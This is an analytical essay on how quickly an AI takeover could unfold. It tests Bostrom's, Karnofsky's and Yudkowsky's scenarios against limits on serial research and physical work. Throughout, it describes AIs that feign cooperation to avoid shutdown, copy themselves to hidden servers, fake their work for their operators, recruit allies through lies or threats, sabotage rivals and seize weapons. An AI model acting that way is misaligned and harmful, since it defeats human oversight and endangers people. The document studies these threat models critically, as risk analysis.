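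*Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, summarises Bostrom's suggestion that a fast mind might cope with a slow world by being very tiny or virtual. A virtual mind could shorten its waiting by working mainly with digital objects, which avoids physical steps. A mind that needed to touch the physical world could use very small devices, which would make those steps fast. Either approach could raise *a*, but only for work that software or tiny machines can do. Software would still have to wait for people if its work consisted of persuading them.

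### Why small machines answer sooner

Sandberg calls the shrinking of the time a computation takes "time compression", and his paper explains why it helps small devices more than large ones. A controller that sends a command to a machine has to wait for the signal to travel there and back, and for the machine to move. Both waits grow with the size of the machine. If *L* is its length in metres, *v* the speed of the signal and *K* the machine's sluggishness in seconds per metre, then:

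delay in seconds = (2/*v* + *K*) × *L*

To get the delay in processor cycles, one multiplies by the processor's frequency, *f*. (The paper prints *f* as a divisor, which works only if *f* stands for the length of a cycle, not for the frequency.)

A robot arm one metre long that needs a tenth of a second to respond has a *K* of 0.1. The signal's travel time, about ten billionths of a second, hardly matters. Before the arm has moved, a two-gigahertz processor runs through 200 million cycles, and a mind with *s* = 1,000,000 waits 28 subjective hours. If the arm were a thousandth of a millimetre long and *K* stayed the same, it would respond in a ten-millionth of a second, which is 200 cycles, or a tenth of a subjective second. The arm would then seem about as responsive to that mind as a person's own arm does to the person.

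The formula gives the time for one movement, and small arms make small movements. Filling a cubic metre with cubes a thousandth of a millimetre wide takes 10¹⁸ placements. One arm placing ten million cubes a second would need about 3,200 years. A billion arms would need under two minutes, if they never ran out of material or got in one another's way. Bostrom's small devices are therefore fast at large jobs only in enormous numbers, and somebody or something has to make the first ones with slower tools.

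Measurement has a similar limit, because little light or sound reaches a sensor in each short interval. Sandberg writes that the world is "dim and noisy" to a fast sensor. If a sample gives off a thousand photons a second and a detector reads it a million times a second, almost every reading is empty. The AI has to wait for enough photons to tell a result from noise, or find a brighter signal. Distance also delays communication. A message through optical fibre to the far side of the Earth and back takes about 0.19 seconds, so an AI with *s* = 1,000,000 spread across the internet would wait more than two subjective days for an answer from a distant part of itself.

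Once a controller is faster than the thing it controls, more speed mainly improves its decisions. Sandberg's example is the car airbag, whose electronics have to decide whether to inflate the bag within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. Dedicated circuits could already do this in the early 1970s, and faster ones have since mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Similarly, if an AI is waiting for a delivery, thinking faster mainly improves its decisions.

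Such an AI could also react before its overseers did. Sandberg uses the term "cybernetic gaps" for the growing difference in speed between computation and the people meant to control it. An AI that sees someone reach for a switch has plenty of subjective time to respond, even if the rest of its plan is almost entirely waiting. Its advantage in a confrontation therefore doesn't depend on a high value of *a* for the plan as a whole.

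### The four phases

Bostrom's sixth chapter describes how an AI might take over. *Superintelligence 8*, the same reading group's guide to that chapter, lists six "superpowers" that the AI might use, each superior to the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing comes closest to pure thought. The AI would have to wait for people in social manipulation, for experiments in technology research, and for customers and suppliers in economic production. Hacking can be very fast, although an intruder sometimes has to wait for an employee to open a message.

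The scenario has four phases:

| Phase | What happens | What ends it | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-criticality | Researchers build a "seed AI", which helps more and more with its own improvement | The AI does most of the work | Human research |
| Recursive self-improvement | The AI improves itself and gains any superpowers it lacked | The AI is strongly superintelligent | Thinking and computing, plus any tests or new hardware |
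| Covert preparation | The AI makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and escapes human control if it has to | The AI no longer needs to hide | Some planning, then people, purchases and physical work |
| Overt implementation | The AI carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset | The AI has what it wants | Physical action |

*Superintelligence* doesn't give a duration for any of the phases. A new phase begins when the AI gains an ability or no longer has to hide something. In the third phase, the AI conceals its intentions so that the programmers won't shut it down, and the fourth begins when it is capable enough to stop concealing them. Under this description, the third phase could last a weekend or ten years, and in either case people would see only the fourth as a takeover.

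This supports reading the scenario as a story about secrecy rather than speed. If preparation takes five years and the open attack takes a day, the victims see a one-day takeover, although 99.9% of the time it took had passed before they knew about it. In that case, the AI's plan may have a remainder of years.

However, the longer the AI acts in secret, the more likely people are to discover what it is doing, even if the chance of discovery is the same each month.

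| Length of covert preparation | Chance of discovery at 2% a month | Chance of discovery at 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.5% | 2% |
| Three months | 6% | 27% |
| Two years | 38% | 92% |

The monthly figures are invented, and a real risk of detection would vary with how visible the AI's activities were. Thinking leaves few traces beyond the use of computers, and a conversation may look innocent. A factory is hard to hide, but the AI might only have to hide what the factory was for. If people trusted the AI, they might build what it asked for and regard the result as an ordinary investment.

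Fast thinking also helps with the deception. The AI can spend the equivalent of weeks on every sentence and check its story for contradictions. This could lower the monthly chance of discovery, though it wouldn't make deliveries arrive sooner. So in the third phase, secrecy can make up for a long remainder, but only if the risk of discovery stays low throughout the preparation.

It can't do the same for the second phase so easily. Before the AI is superintelligent, its developers may be watching its abilities closely, and it is less able to hide them. If self-improvement took two years, people would probably notice an increasingly capable machine well before it could deceive everyone. They might not understand the danger, but they would have had a chance to study the machine.

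In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to people with a person's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's. If Davis is right, the fourth phase might never begin, however long the AI prepared, but even if he is wrong, the preparation could still be slow.

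### Fast takeoff

Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the growth of an AI's intelligence from roughly human level to radical superintelligence, which is not yet a takeover. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom warns in *Superintelligence* that in a fast takeoff "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

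A fast takeoff does need *a* to be close to one, at least for the work of improving the AI. If human researchers would need ten years for the same improvement, a takeoff of two days requires an *a* of at least 0.9995. Bostrom doesn't use such a fraction. He describes growth with a schematic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, most of the effort comes from people. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the AI itself, so each gain in intelligence increases the effort available for the next. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. Bostrom says the doubling time might be only seconds in some scenarios.

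The equation has no separate term for waiting, although a wait could count as part of recalcitrance. Suppose intelligence has to double 20 times, about a millionfold increase, and each doubling includes one step of fixed length that faster thinking can't shorten. If that step is an hour-long test, the takeoff lasts at least 20 hours, which still counts as fast. If it is a month-long training run, the minimum is 20 months, and if it is building a chip factory that takes two years, the minimum is 40 years. A cleverer AI might find a way to skip some of these steps, however.

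Bostrom makes the same distinction in words. He expects growth within seconds only if it happens "at electronic speeds", through better algorithms or through hardware and information that already exist. Growth that requires new computers or manufacturing equipment would take somewhat longer. He writes that building more factories and advancing computing technology normally takes several years, but that superintelligence would radically shorten this lag once it had revolutionised manufacturing. An AI that needs new factories in order to become superintelligent would have to wait for them to be built by existing methods.

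His case for a fast takeoff therefore relies on what he calls overhangs. A hardware overhang exists if there are already enough computers to run vast numbers of copies of a newly developed AI. With a program that runs on a PC, a million dollars would buy a thousandfold expansion, and cloud services would save the wait for delivery. A content overhang exists if the AI can suddenly absorb knowledge that people have already written down. In both cases, other people completed the slow steps before the clock started. (Bostrom's own illustration of a content overhang, an AI that masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks, is already a little too slow for his fast category.)

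### From takeoff to decisive advantage

A project has a decisive strategic advantage if it is so far ahead that it could dominate the world. SuperSummary's *Plot Summary*, a study guide, reports that Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, and that this raises the possibility of a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

As with Yudkowsky's first-mover effect, the outcome also depends on how far behind the next project is. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead, and its AI goes through takeoff in two days but then needs two years to turn its intelligence into power. A rival with an equally fast takeoff would go through it about six months later, while the first AI is still gaining power. The leader keeps its advantage only if takeoff and gaining power together take less time than its lead, or if it can hold its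 rivals back.

The second possibility needs little physical work. A superintelligence that is good at hacking might damage a competitor's computers or corrupt its results within hours, and then spend two years on its factories. Bostrom's conclusion could hold with a low *a* for the whole plan, provided that sabotage is fast, effective and hard to trace. This is a narrower requirement than a fast route to nanotechnology, but a rival could still disrupt the plan by disconnecting its own computers or finding out who attacked it.

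### Fodor's objections

Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, accuses Bostrom of assuming the speed that he sets out to prove. On the content overhang, Fodor replies that the time it takes to get from one version of an AI to a better one matters, not how fast a finished AI can read. On the hardware overhang, he doubts that researchers with a promising system would leave powerful hardware unused for years. By the time their AI reached human level, it would probably be running on nearly as many computers as they could get, so the slow steps would still be ahead of it.

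His objection from the speed of science is that scientific and engineering projects don't go from clearly below human level to clearly above it in days. He points out that only people can do the research until machines match them. Bostrom's takeoff starts at that point, so much of this objection concerns the years before the takeoff. But it has some force afterwards too. Bostrom himself says that people still supply most of the effort between human level and the crossover, and he remarks elsewhere that organisations run by humans are confined to human timescales. For a takeoff to last only days, the AI must pass through this stage almost at once.

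Fodor then grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence appears quickly. Like Kelly, he argues that it would still have to run physical experiments to develop new technologies. He thinks computer simulations could replace few of these experiments, because most would need far too much computing power. The superintelligence would also need energy, raw materials, factories, trained staff, and lawyers to obtain permits. He estimates that all this would take "many years or even decades". Better construction technology wouldn't help at the start, because somebody would first have to build it with existing machines.

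Fodor concludes that the need for factories rules out a fast takeoff, but this doesn't follow. An AI that already has enough computers could become superintelligent in an afternoon without owning any factories. The objection is much stronger when applied to how soon the AI could gain a decisive advantage. It directly challenges Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would radically shorten the time needed to build factories, because the AI would need some means of building the first improved one. Fodor doesn't derive his estimate of years or decades, though. He seems to assume that the AI must build up something like an industrial economy and an army of its own. An AI that could take over existing ones, or that didn't need them, wouldn't have to wait as long.

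*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* is more cautious. It finds no nontrivial lower bound on how long an AI might take to become superhuman, and describes it as plausible that AI systems could become dominant actors within days or weeks. That counts against Fodor's certainty. But the lack of a known minimum leaves both short and long times possible, and is no reason to expect short ones.

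### How much arrives by post

In the comments on Fodor's essay, a reader called Denkenberger brought up Yudkowsky's mail-order proteins. Fodor replied that far too little protein can arrive in a few days to make weapons that could compete with the world's armed forces. To make its own protein, the AI would need laboratories, which take time to build and equip. He thought all these difficulties could be overcome, but not in days.

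Denkenberger answered that a tiny amount would be enough if the machinery copied itself. If it started with as much protein as one human genome and doubled about every 100 seconds, it could consume the living matter around it, concentrate uranium from the sea and produce a million intercontinental missiles in about two hours. Denkenberger thought two hours was probably optimistic but that days, with "no lawyers required", was reasonable.

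The doubling calculation is roughly right. A human genome weighs a few trillionths of a gram. If a missile weighs 35 tonnes, growing from the mass of one genome to the mass of a million missiles takes about 82 doublings, or two and a quarter hours at 100 seconds each. As in Yudkowsky's scenario, the result depends on the doubling time, and Denkenberger gives no evidence for 100 seconds beyond a belief that this is about the ideal.

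Another commenter looked at the supply of uranium instead. Seawater contains about 3 micrograms per litre, of which only 0.72% is the isotope that bombs use. The commenter calculated that one 50-kilogram bomb core, enriched to 80%, would require 18 cubic kilometres of seawater, and that a million would take more water than the Mediterranean holds. These volumes are ten times too high. The commenter's own figures give about 1.9 cubic kilometres for one bomb and half the Mediterranean for a million. The objection still holds, because the machines can't collect uranium faster than water reaches them, however quickly they copy themselves. To get through that much water in two hours, they would have to process more than a million times the flow of the Amazon.

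The commenter also expected bacteria and other microbes to eat or sabotage any biological machines the AI released. Denkenberger replied that human designs can outperform natural organisms in many ways, but conceded the point about uranium and suggested that the AI could instead hold the world hostage with engineered viruses or use a method people haven't thought of.

A weapon that multiplies in its victims doesn't require a million tonnes of material, so Fodor's objection about quantity loses most of its force. His objection about experiments still applies, because the AI would have to know that the weapon worked. The appeal to an unknown method is harder to assess, because without knowing the method, no one can refute the appeal or estimate how long the method would take.

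### The remainder test

In Bostrom's scenario, the remainder is the time between the end of the takeoff and when the AI no longer needs to hide. The table applies the three settings to that interval, except in the second row, where the wait happens during the takeoff.

| Conclusion | One week | Three months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast mind could do a millennium of purely intellectual work in a day | Holds | Holds | Holds |
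| The takeoff itself could be fast | Borderline | Fails; the takeoff is moderate | Fails; the takeoff is moderate |
| The AI could prepare a takeover unnoticed | Probably holds | Holds if the preparations look harmless | Holds only if people misunderstand what they see for two years |
| The leading project gains a decisive advantage | Holds with a lead of a little over a week | Needs a longer lead or successful sabotage | Needs a lead of more than two years or lasting sabotage |
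| People get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe | Probably holds | Depends on whether they can still shut it down | Depends on whether they can still shut it down |
| An unfriendly superintelligence could eventually cause a catastrophe | Holds | Holds | Holds, if nobody stops it |

The last conclusion is the book's central one, and it doesn't depend on any particular speed. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a formal reconstruction of the argument, includes the premise that a superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on Earth under its control, with no limit on how long that takes.

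The claim that people would have only one chance is more open to challenge. In his preface, Bostrom writes that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it exists, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. To do that from the first day, it would have to survive, but it would not need to own factories or weapons. It could survive, for instance, by copying itself to computers that nobody knows about, or by giving its developers no reason to turn it off. Both depend mostly on software and persuasion, and could be quick. If the remainder is two years, though, it would have to keep surviving for that long on machines that people supply with electricity.

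## Karnofsky's "AI could defeat all of us combined"

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he briefly summarises Bostrom's case that an AI with "cognitive superpowers" could overpower everyone, and says the danger doesn't depend on it. His own argument needs only a very large number of AIs with roughly human abilities. By defeat he means that people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". The argument has six premises:

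1. Somebody develops an AI that can do more or less any job a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. Developing this AI takes so much more computing than running it that its developers can soon run several hundred million copies.
3. The copies earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to use them more efficiently, until there are billions of copies.
4. The AIs want to defeat humanity and cooperate with one another to do it.
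5. They find somewhere to operate where people can't shut them down.
6. From there, they gather enough allies, equipment and weapons to overpower everybody else.

Karnofsky assumes the fourth premise for the sake of argument and leaves the reasons for it to other essays. None of the six premises requires an AI to think faster than a person.

### Three hundred million workers

Karnofsky assumes that training the AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

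The result is a total amount of work, so the number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long the training lasted. If training took a year, the computers used for it could run about 300 million copies at a time. If it took three months, they could run almost 1.3 billion.

Karnofsky made these assumptions in 2022, adapting them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for a scenario in which such an AI arrives around 2036. The research institute Epoch AI made a comparable estimate for existing systems in October 2025. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts the number at about 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Karnofsky's figure is at the very top of that range. Epoch AI counts only work on tasks that AI can already do, so its 7 million workers couldn't replace 7 million people.

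Karnofsky's assumption about how much computing power the AI needs looks reasonable, at least for software tasks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token, a short piece of text, and that a person thinks at about eight tokens a second. Matching that pace takes 1 to 5 trillion FLOP per second, far less than Karnofsky's 100 trillion. But on software tasks, GPT-5 needs more tokens than a person would think in an hour to do an hour of human work, which raises the requirement to between 3 and 170 trillion FLOP per second.

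His training figure, 10³⁰ FLOP, is much further from current practice. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power to run its models at about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At that rate, 10³⁰ FLOP would take around 270 years. The leading companies have expanded since, but Karnofsky's scenario still requires far larger machines. If human-level AI arrived after a training run of only 10²⁷ FLOP, and each copy needed as much computing to run as he assumes, his method would give about 300,000 copies running for a year.

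### Fewer copies at first

Developers have found that AI models often do better on hard problems when they use more computing per answer. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, a forum essay that cites Karnofsky's estimate, argues that the first AIs to match top human experts may therefore be very expensive to run. In its example, a company has $15 million worth of computing per hour, and each AI costs ten times as much as an expert paid $300 an hour. The company could run 5,000 such AIs, which would do the work of about 20,000 people because they can work around the clock.

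Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes the same point more generally. If each task takes a hundred times as much computing, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, which reduces Karnofsky's 300 million to 3 million. The first human-level AIs might even cost more than human workers. That would undermine the third premise, because copies that cost more than they earn can't pay for further copies.

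A commenter on the forum essay replied that if costs then fell sharply within three months, the outcome would be much the same. The essay's author accepted that the shortage might last three months or less. But costs would then have to fall much faster than in the essay's own calculation, where efficiency improves fiftyfold in a year. At that rate, 20,000 human equivalents would become about 53,000 after three months and a million after a year. The reply therefore holds only if AI research itself accelerates a great deal. The author also thought that even a brief shortage could matter, because once costs fell, the same money would buy AIs much more capable than human experts. The scenario would then again involve superhuman AI, which Karnofsky wanted to do without.

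*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post by a self-described non-specialist, finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but questions whether so many copies are critical to it. Karnofsky does describe how a single AI could start by breaking into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruiting a few people and earning money to rent more computers. In that case the large population comes later, and the plan has to include the time it takes to grow.

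Even 300 million AIs would need to grow about 26-fold to match the number of people. Epoch AI says the number of AI chips can double in a year, and at that rate the increase would take nearly five years. It would take about 13 months if efficiency improved twentyfold a year, which is the forum essay's estimate from one striking example. Renting existing computers could be faster still. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing is outside the leading companies, although the AIs would have to outbid its current users.

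### More workers or faster workers

Computing power that runs 300 million copies at human speed could instead run 300,000 copies at a thousand times human speed, if the computing power each copy needs rises in proportion to its speed. Either group does 300 million years of thinking in a calendar year. In practice, the fastest setups usually need extra computing power.

Both groups now have a plan with three parts. First, they search the world's software for security holes, which would take one person 3 million years but is easy to divide up. Then they do 20 years of research in which every step depends on the result of the one before. Finally, they build a factory, which takes two years.

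| Part of the plan | 300 million copies at human speed | 300,000 copies at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Searching software | 4 days | 4 days |
| Research, one step after another | 20 years | 7 days |
| Building the factory | 2 years | 2 years |
| Whole plan | 22 years | 2 years and 11 days |

Running more copies of an AI shortens work that the copies can divide among themselves, but not a chain of dependent steps. Running the copies faster shortens both, though neither change gets the factory built any sooner. Copies that think at human speed have a thinking speed-up *s* of only 1, so even if a plan's accelerable fraction is close to one, they gain nothing unless they can divide the thinking. Amdahl's original argument, against relying on many parallel processors, was about this case.

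Copies that work day and night have some advantage over people. If the 20 years of research are ordinary working years, an AI that works four times as many hours as a person would finish in five. Real systems may also be both numerous and fast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. They would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed. They would also shorten the 20-year chain to less than five months, because they would be fast as well as numerous.

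### Limits to parallel research

How much the copies achieve depends on whether their research is more like the software search or the 20-year chain. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that some problems are "inherently serial", meaning that nobody can efficiently split them into parts to work on at the same time. Their examples include mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and making decisions in sequence.

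The economist Phil Trammell applies this concern to automated research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He points out that a factory with twice the workers and machines can at least double its output, but a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds hardly anything. In his example, however many engineers try to double a robot factory's productivity, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds.

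Trammell uses "parallelization technology" for anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or software that coordinates a team of AI agents. He describes two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is that training runs and experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments side by side, but each still takes as long. The second is that a million AI researchers have to come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

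AIs should find the coordination easier than people do. New copies can start with everything the others know, and can share code and experimental records without years of training. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing research effort, automated research can accelerate as explosively as the usual models predict. If it falls somewhat behind, the explosion still happens but more slowly. If it falls far enough behind, progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate. Trammell doesn't claim to know which would happen, and says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI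 agents the same research problem and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time.

Karnofsky's third premise is sensitive to this, because it relies on AIs doing research that lets more AIs run on the same hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats such improvements as population growth among automated researchers. If these are the only improvements, the tasks that AI cannot yet do eventually hold up everything else. Karnofsky accepts something similar in *Weak point in most important century*, on Cold Takes, where he says that any tasks left to humans would have to be a small and limited set to avoid slowing things down a lot.

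Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more confident about rapid growth. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent it if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. That would be very fast for an economy, but it would still give people far more time than Yudkowsky's week.

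The same limits apply to people's defences. In a 2023 interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, Karnofsky hopes that human-level AIs might do the equivalent of thousands of years of AI safety research in a few months. Three hundred million copies could supply a thousand years of labour in under two minutes, so the amount of labour is unlikely to be the obstacle. But if most steps in the research depend on earlier ones, having so many copies would help very little.

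### The steps of the campaign

The copies begin as software on other people's computers. Karnofsky lists many ways they could gain power, most of which involve waiting for people or physical processes.

| Step | What the AIs would wait for | How more copies could help |
|---|---|---|
| Earning money from trading and research | Markets and customers | By working in many markets at once |
| Recruiting allies with promises, lies or threats | People's replies and actions | By approaching millions of people at once |
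| Acquiring property and servers | Sellers, contracts and deliveries | By making many purchases at once |
| Faking their work for the company that runs them | Very little | By checking the deception for mistakes |
| Developing weapons, such as bioweapons | Experiments | By running more experiments side by side |
| Building factories, robots and military equipment | Construction and supplies | By directing more sites at once |
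| Breaking into computer systems worldwide | Sometimes a careless employee | By searching for more weaknesses at once |

A million copies can write to a million people in the time it takes one copy to write to one person. But if the plan depends on persuading a particular head of government, a million copies won't persuade that person a million times faster. More copies shorten the persuasion only when persuading someone else would work just as well.

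Karnofsky gives this campaign no timetable. He expects the AIs to come to rival human civilisation "quickly" in numbers and resources, but says it is hard to know how fast they could develop technologies or make money. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* summarises him as claiming that the AIs secure physical sites "in a short period". Karnofsky claims only that the AIs could do this, and the summary adds the timing.

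Karnofsky's numbers support the conclusion that AIs could win, even if the steps that faster thinking can't shorten take a long time, as long as nobody shuts the AIs down in the meantime. The numbers don't show that the AIs would win quickly, because several hundred million AI workers may still have to wait two years for a factory to be built.

The argument therefore depends on the AIs avoiding shutdown, which Karnofsky discusses in an appendix. He suggests that they could set up a headquarters on land that officially belongs to human allies, or secretly use a company's own servers. Later they might have enough weapons and allies that governments would hesitate to attack them, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries. They could also spread out over several sites, some underground.

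Karnofsky thinks a relatively modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs. With recent hardware, this looks doubtful. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers need the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, so 300 million workers would need around 20 million. Somebody would probably notice that many chips and the electricity they use. A smaller group would be easier to hide, as could a large one in future with better chips or software.

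### Robots and weapons that people hand over

Karnofsky expects people to do much of the slow work themselves. Using AI is profitable, so he thinks companies and governments will put AIs in charge of important decisions, and perhaps of large numbers of cars, robots and military drones. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well meanwhile and wait for an opportunity to act together. If they operate enough military equipment by then, defending a piece of territory could be fairly straightforward.

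In this scenario, the slow physical steps happen before the takeover begins. Suppose people spend 15 years building a fleet of robots and connecting them to AI, and the AIs then take control of the fleet within a week. Nobody has to hide the construction, because everyone involved considers it ordinary business. A fast takeover of this sort requires people to hand over enough physical power before the attack and the AIs to conceal their intentions until then, but it doesn't require the AIs to build anything quickly.

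The build-up is also one of Karnofsky's answers to the objection that AIs have no bodies. He adds that AIs without robots could pay or persuade people to act for them. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and thinks we should be worried about them. The comparison makes it plausible that beings without bodies on Earth could do serious harm, but it doesn't suggest that they could do it soon, since the people on the other planet would have to wait for human helpers too.

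AIs also need robots or people to keep their computers running. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI quotes the claim that few if any robots have the dexterity to repair power lines or replace failing servers. The reader expects this to change soon and wonders whether governments should ban such robots so that computers still need people. Until such robots exist, AIs that killed or imprisoned everyone would risk shutting themselves down. They would have to keep some people working or build capable robots first, and building the robots could lengthen the remainder.

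Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as AIs caught lying or stealing, but doubts that these would lead people to stop a takeover. He compares the situation to a civil war or revolution, where people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. One reader replied that humans might also mobilize quickly, because almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so have a strong reason to unite against it. The reader admitted, though, that humanity has a patchy record of solving global problems together.

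Karnofsky's comparison is persuasive about how suddenly an open attack might start. It is less helpful about the period before the attack, when people may have years to investigate incidents or keep AIs away from weapons. They might not use that time, particularly if AIs are making them a lot of money.

### The remainder test

For this argument, the remainder is the part of the campaign that neither faster thinking nor more AI copies can shorten, counted from when the AIs start carrying it out. The table is based on the assumption that the AIs want to defeat humanity.

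| Conclusion | One week | Three months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity | Holds | Holds | Holds if they stay safe from shutdown |
| People would have no time to react to warning signs | Probably holds | Holds if the signs are ambiguous | Fails, unless the AIs can hide or protect themselves |
| Large numbers alone would make the takeover quick | Fails if the plan includes years of serial thinking | Fails if the plan includes years of serial thinking | Fails |
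| AIs owned by rival companies and governments would not keep one another in check | Holds if the AIs cooperate | Holds if the AIs cooperate | Holds only if they cooperate for two years |
| Misaligned AI is already worth worrying about | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The longer the part of a takeover that faster thinking can't shorten, the longer the AIs must keep cooperating. They would have more chances to fall out, or to betray one another to people, in two years than in a week. AIs trained in very similar ways may have similar goals, which would help them stay united, but nobody knows how similar those goals would be.

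Karnofsky thinks the danger depends a great deal on speed. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he calls "explosively fast progress" the unifying threat from AI, and expects months or years to pass between roughly human-level systems and ones that advance science very rapidly. He says he wouldn't be that worried if AI instead spent a decade slightly below human level, another at about human level and a third slightly above it, because people could adapt along the way. If two years remained, they would have far less time to do so.

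## From "diamondoid bacteria" to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Karnofsky's AIs can wait while people build robots and weapons for them, but Yudkowsky has usually described an AI that soon needs no human help. His *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Its second point condenses his 2008 mail-order scenario to a sentence and changes the ending. The AI's first tiny machines now build "diamondoid bacteria", devices that run on sunlight and copy themselves from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. These spread around the world, hide inside people and attack at the same time.

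Yudkowsky doesn't say in this passage how long any of this takes, and he doesn't repeat the one-week estimate from 2008. He writes that losing to such an AI would be at least as deadly as everyone dropping dead "within the same second", but he is describing the strike. Machines that strike on a timer could spend a month or ten years spreading first, and the attack would look the same to the victims.

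*AGI Ruin* makes a weaker general claim about timing, that events won't by default happen slowly enough for people to react easily. Yudkowsky's evidence is AlphaZero, a program that overtook all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. But self-play happens entirely inside a computer, with no waiting for outside events, so effectively all of AlphaZero's learning process could be accelerated.

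Yudkowsky calls the scenario his "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better. He therefore isn't predicting that it will use this method. A lower bound on ability doesn't limit how long the method takes, because the AI could still carry it out if it took twenty years. The method does have to be possible, though, so the scenario is open to technical criticism.

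The figures that *AGI Ruin* does give are for how soon rivals would catch up. Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. A developer with a safe AI would therefore have to use it quickly for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building an unsafe one. His example, a deliberate overestimate of what is needed, is to have nanomachines burn all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He repeatedly imagines a rival catching up within six months. So the pivotal act also depends on fast construction, because nanomachines that took two years to build would probably arrive too late.

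### How far the laboratory work got

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a physicist who simulates very small structures on computers, investigated the science behind the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). Only Yudkowsky and people quoting him seemed to use the phrase, but scientists had worked on a related idea called diamondoid mechanosynthesis. Diamondoids are carbon and hydrogen molecules with a strong, cage-like structure. Mechanosynthesis means pushing individual atoms or molecules into place with a tool, whereas in ordinary chemistry they collide at random until they react. It could in principle be used to build complicated objects piece by piece.

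In the early 2000s, a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration planned to progress from placing single molecules to a factory that could copy itself. It hoped to complete the first three of four stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all the publications it listed were theoretical or computational. One examined a tool for putting a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Nothing can simply grip and let go at that scale, so the tool has to bond to its cargo and then break the bond. In the simulations, the better of two designs failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five. (A later paper reports that it works every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.)

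The only team to attempt experiments, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images of its surface. Without a clear image, nobody can tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. The group then switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and operated a tiny mechanical switch. As far as titotal could find, the collaboration never placed a carbon atom on diamond.

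Titotal guesses that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Past forecasts have been far too early. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

Very few people work on the problem, so a large human programme might take much less than 60 years even without AI. The estimate therefore doesn't show how long an AI would have to wait. Cutting 60 years to one by faster thinking alone would require an accelerable fraction of at least 0.983, but the estimate doesn't show whether the true fraction is above or below that. Working that out would require knowing how many experiments have to be done in sequence and how long each takes.

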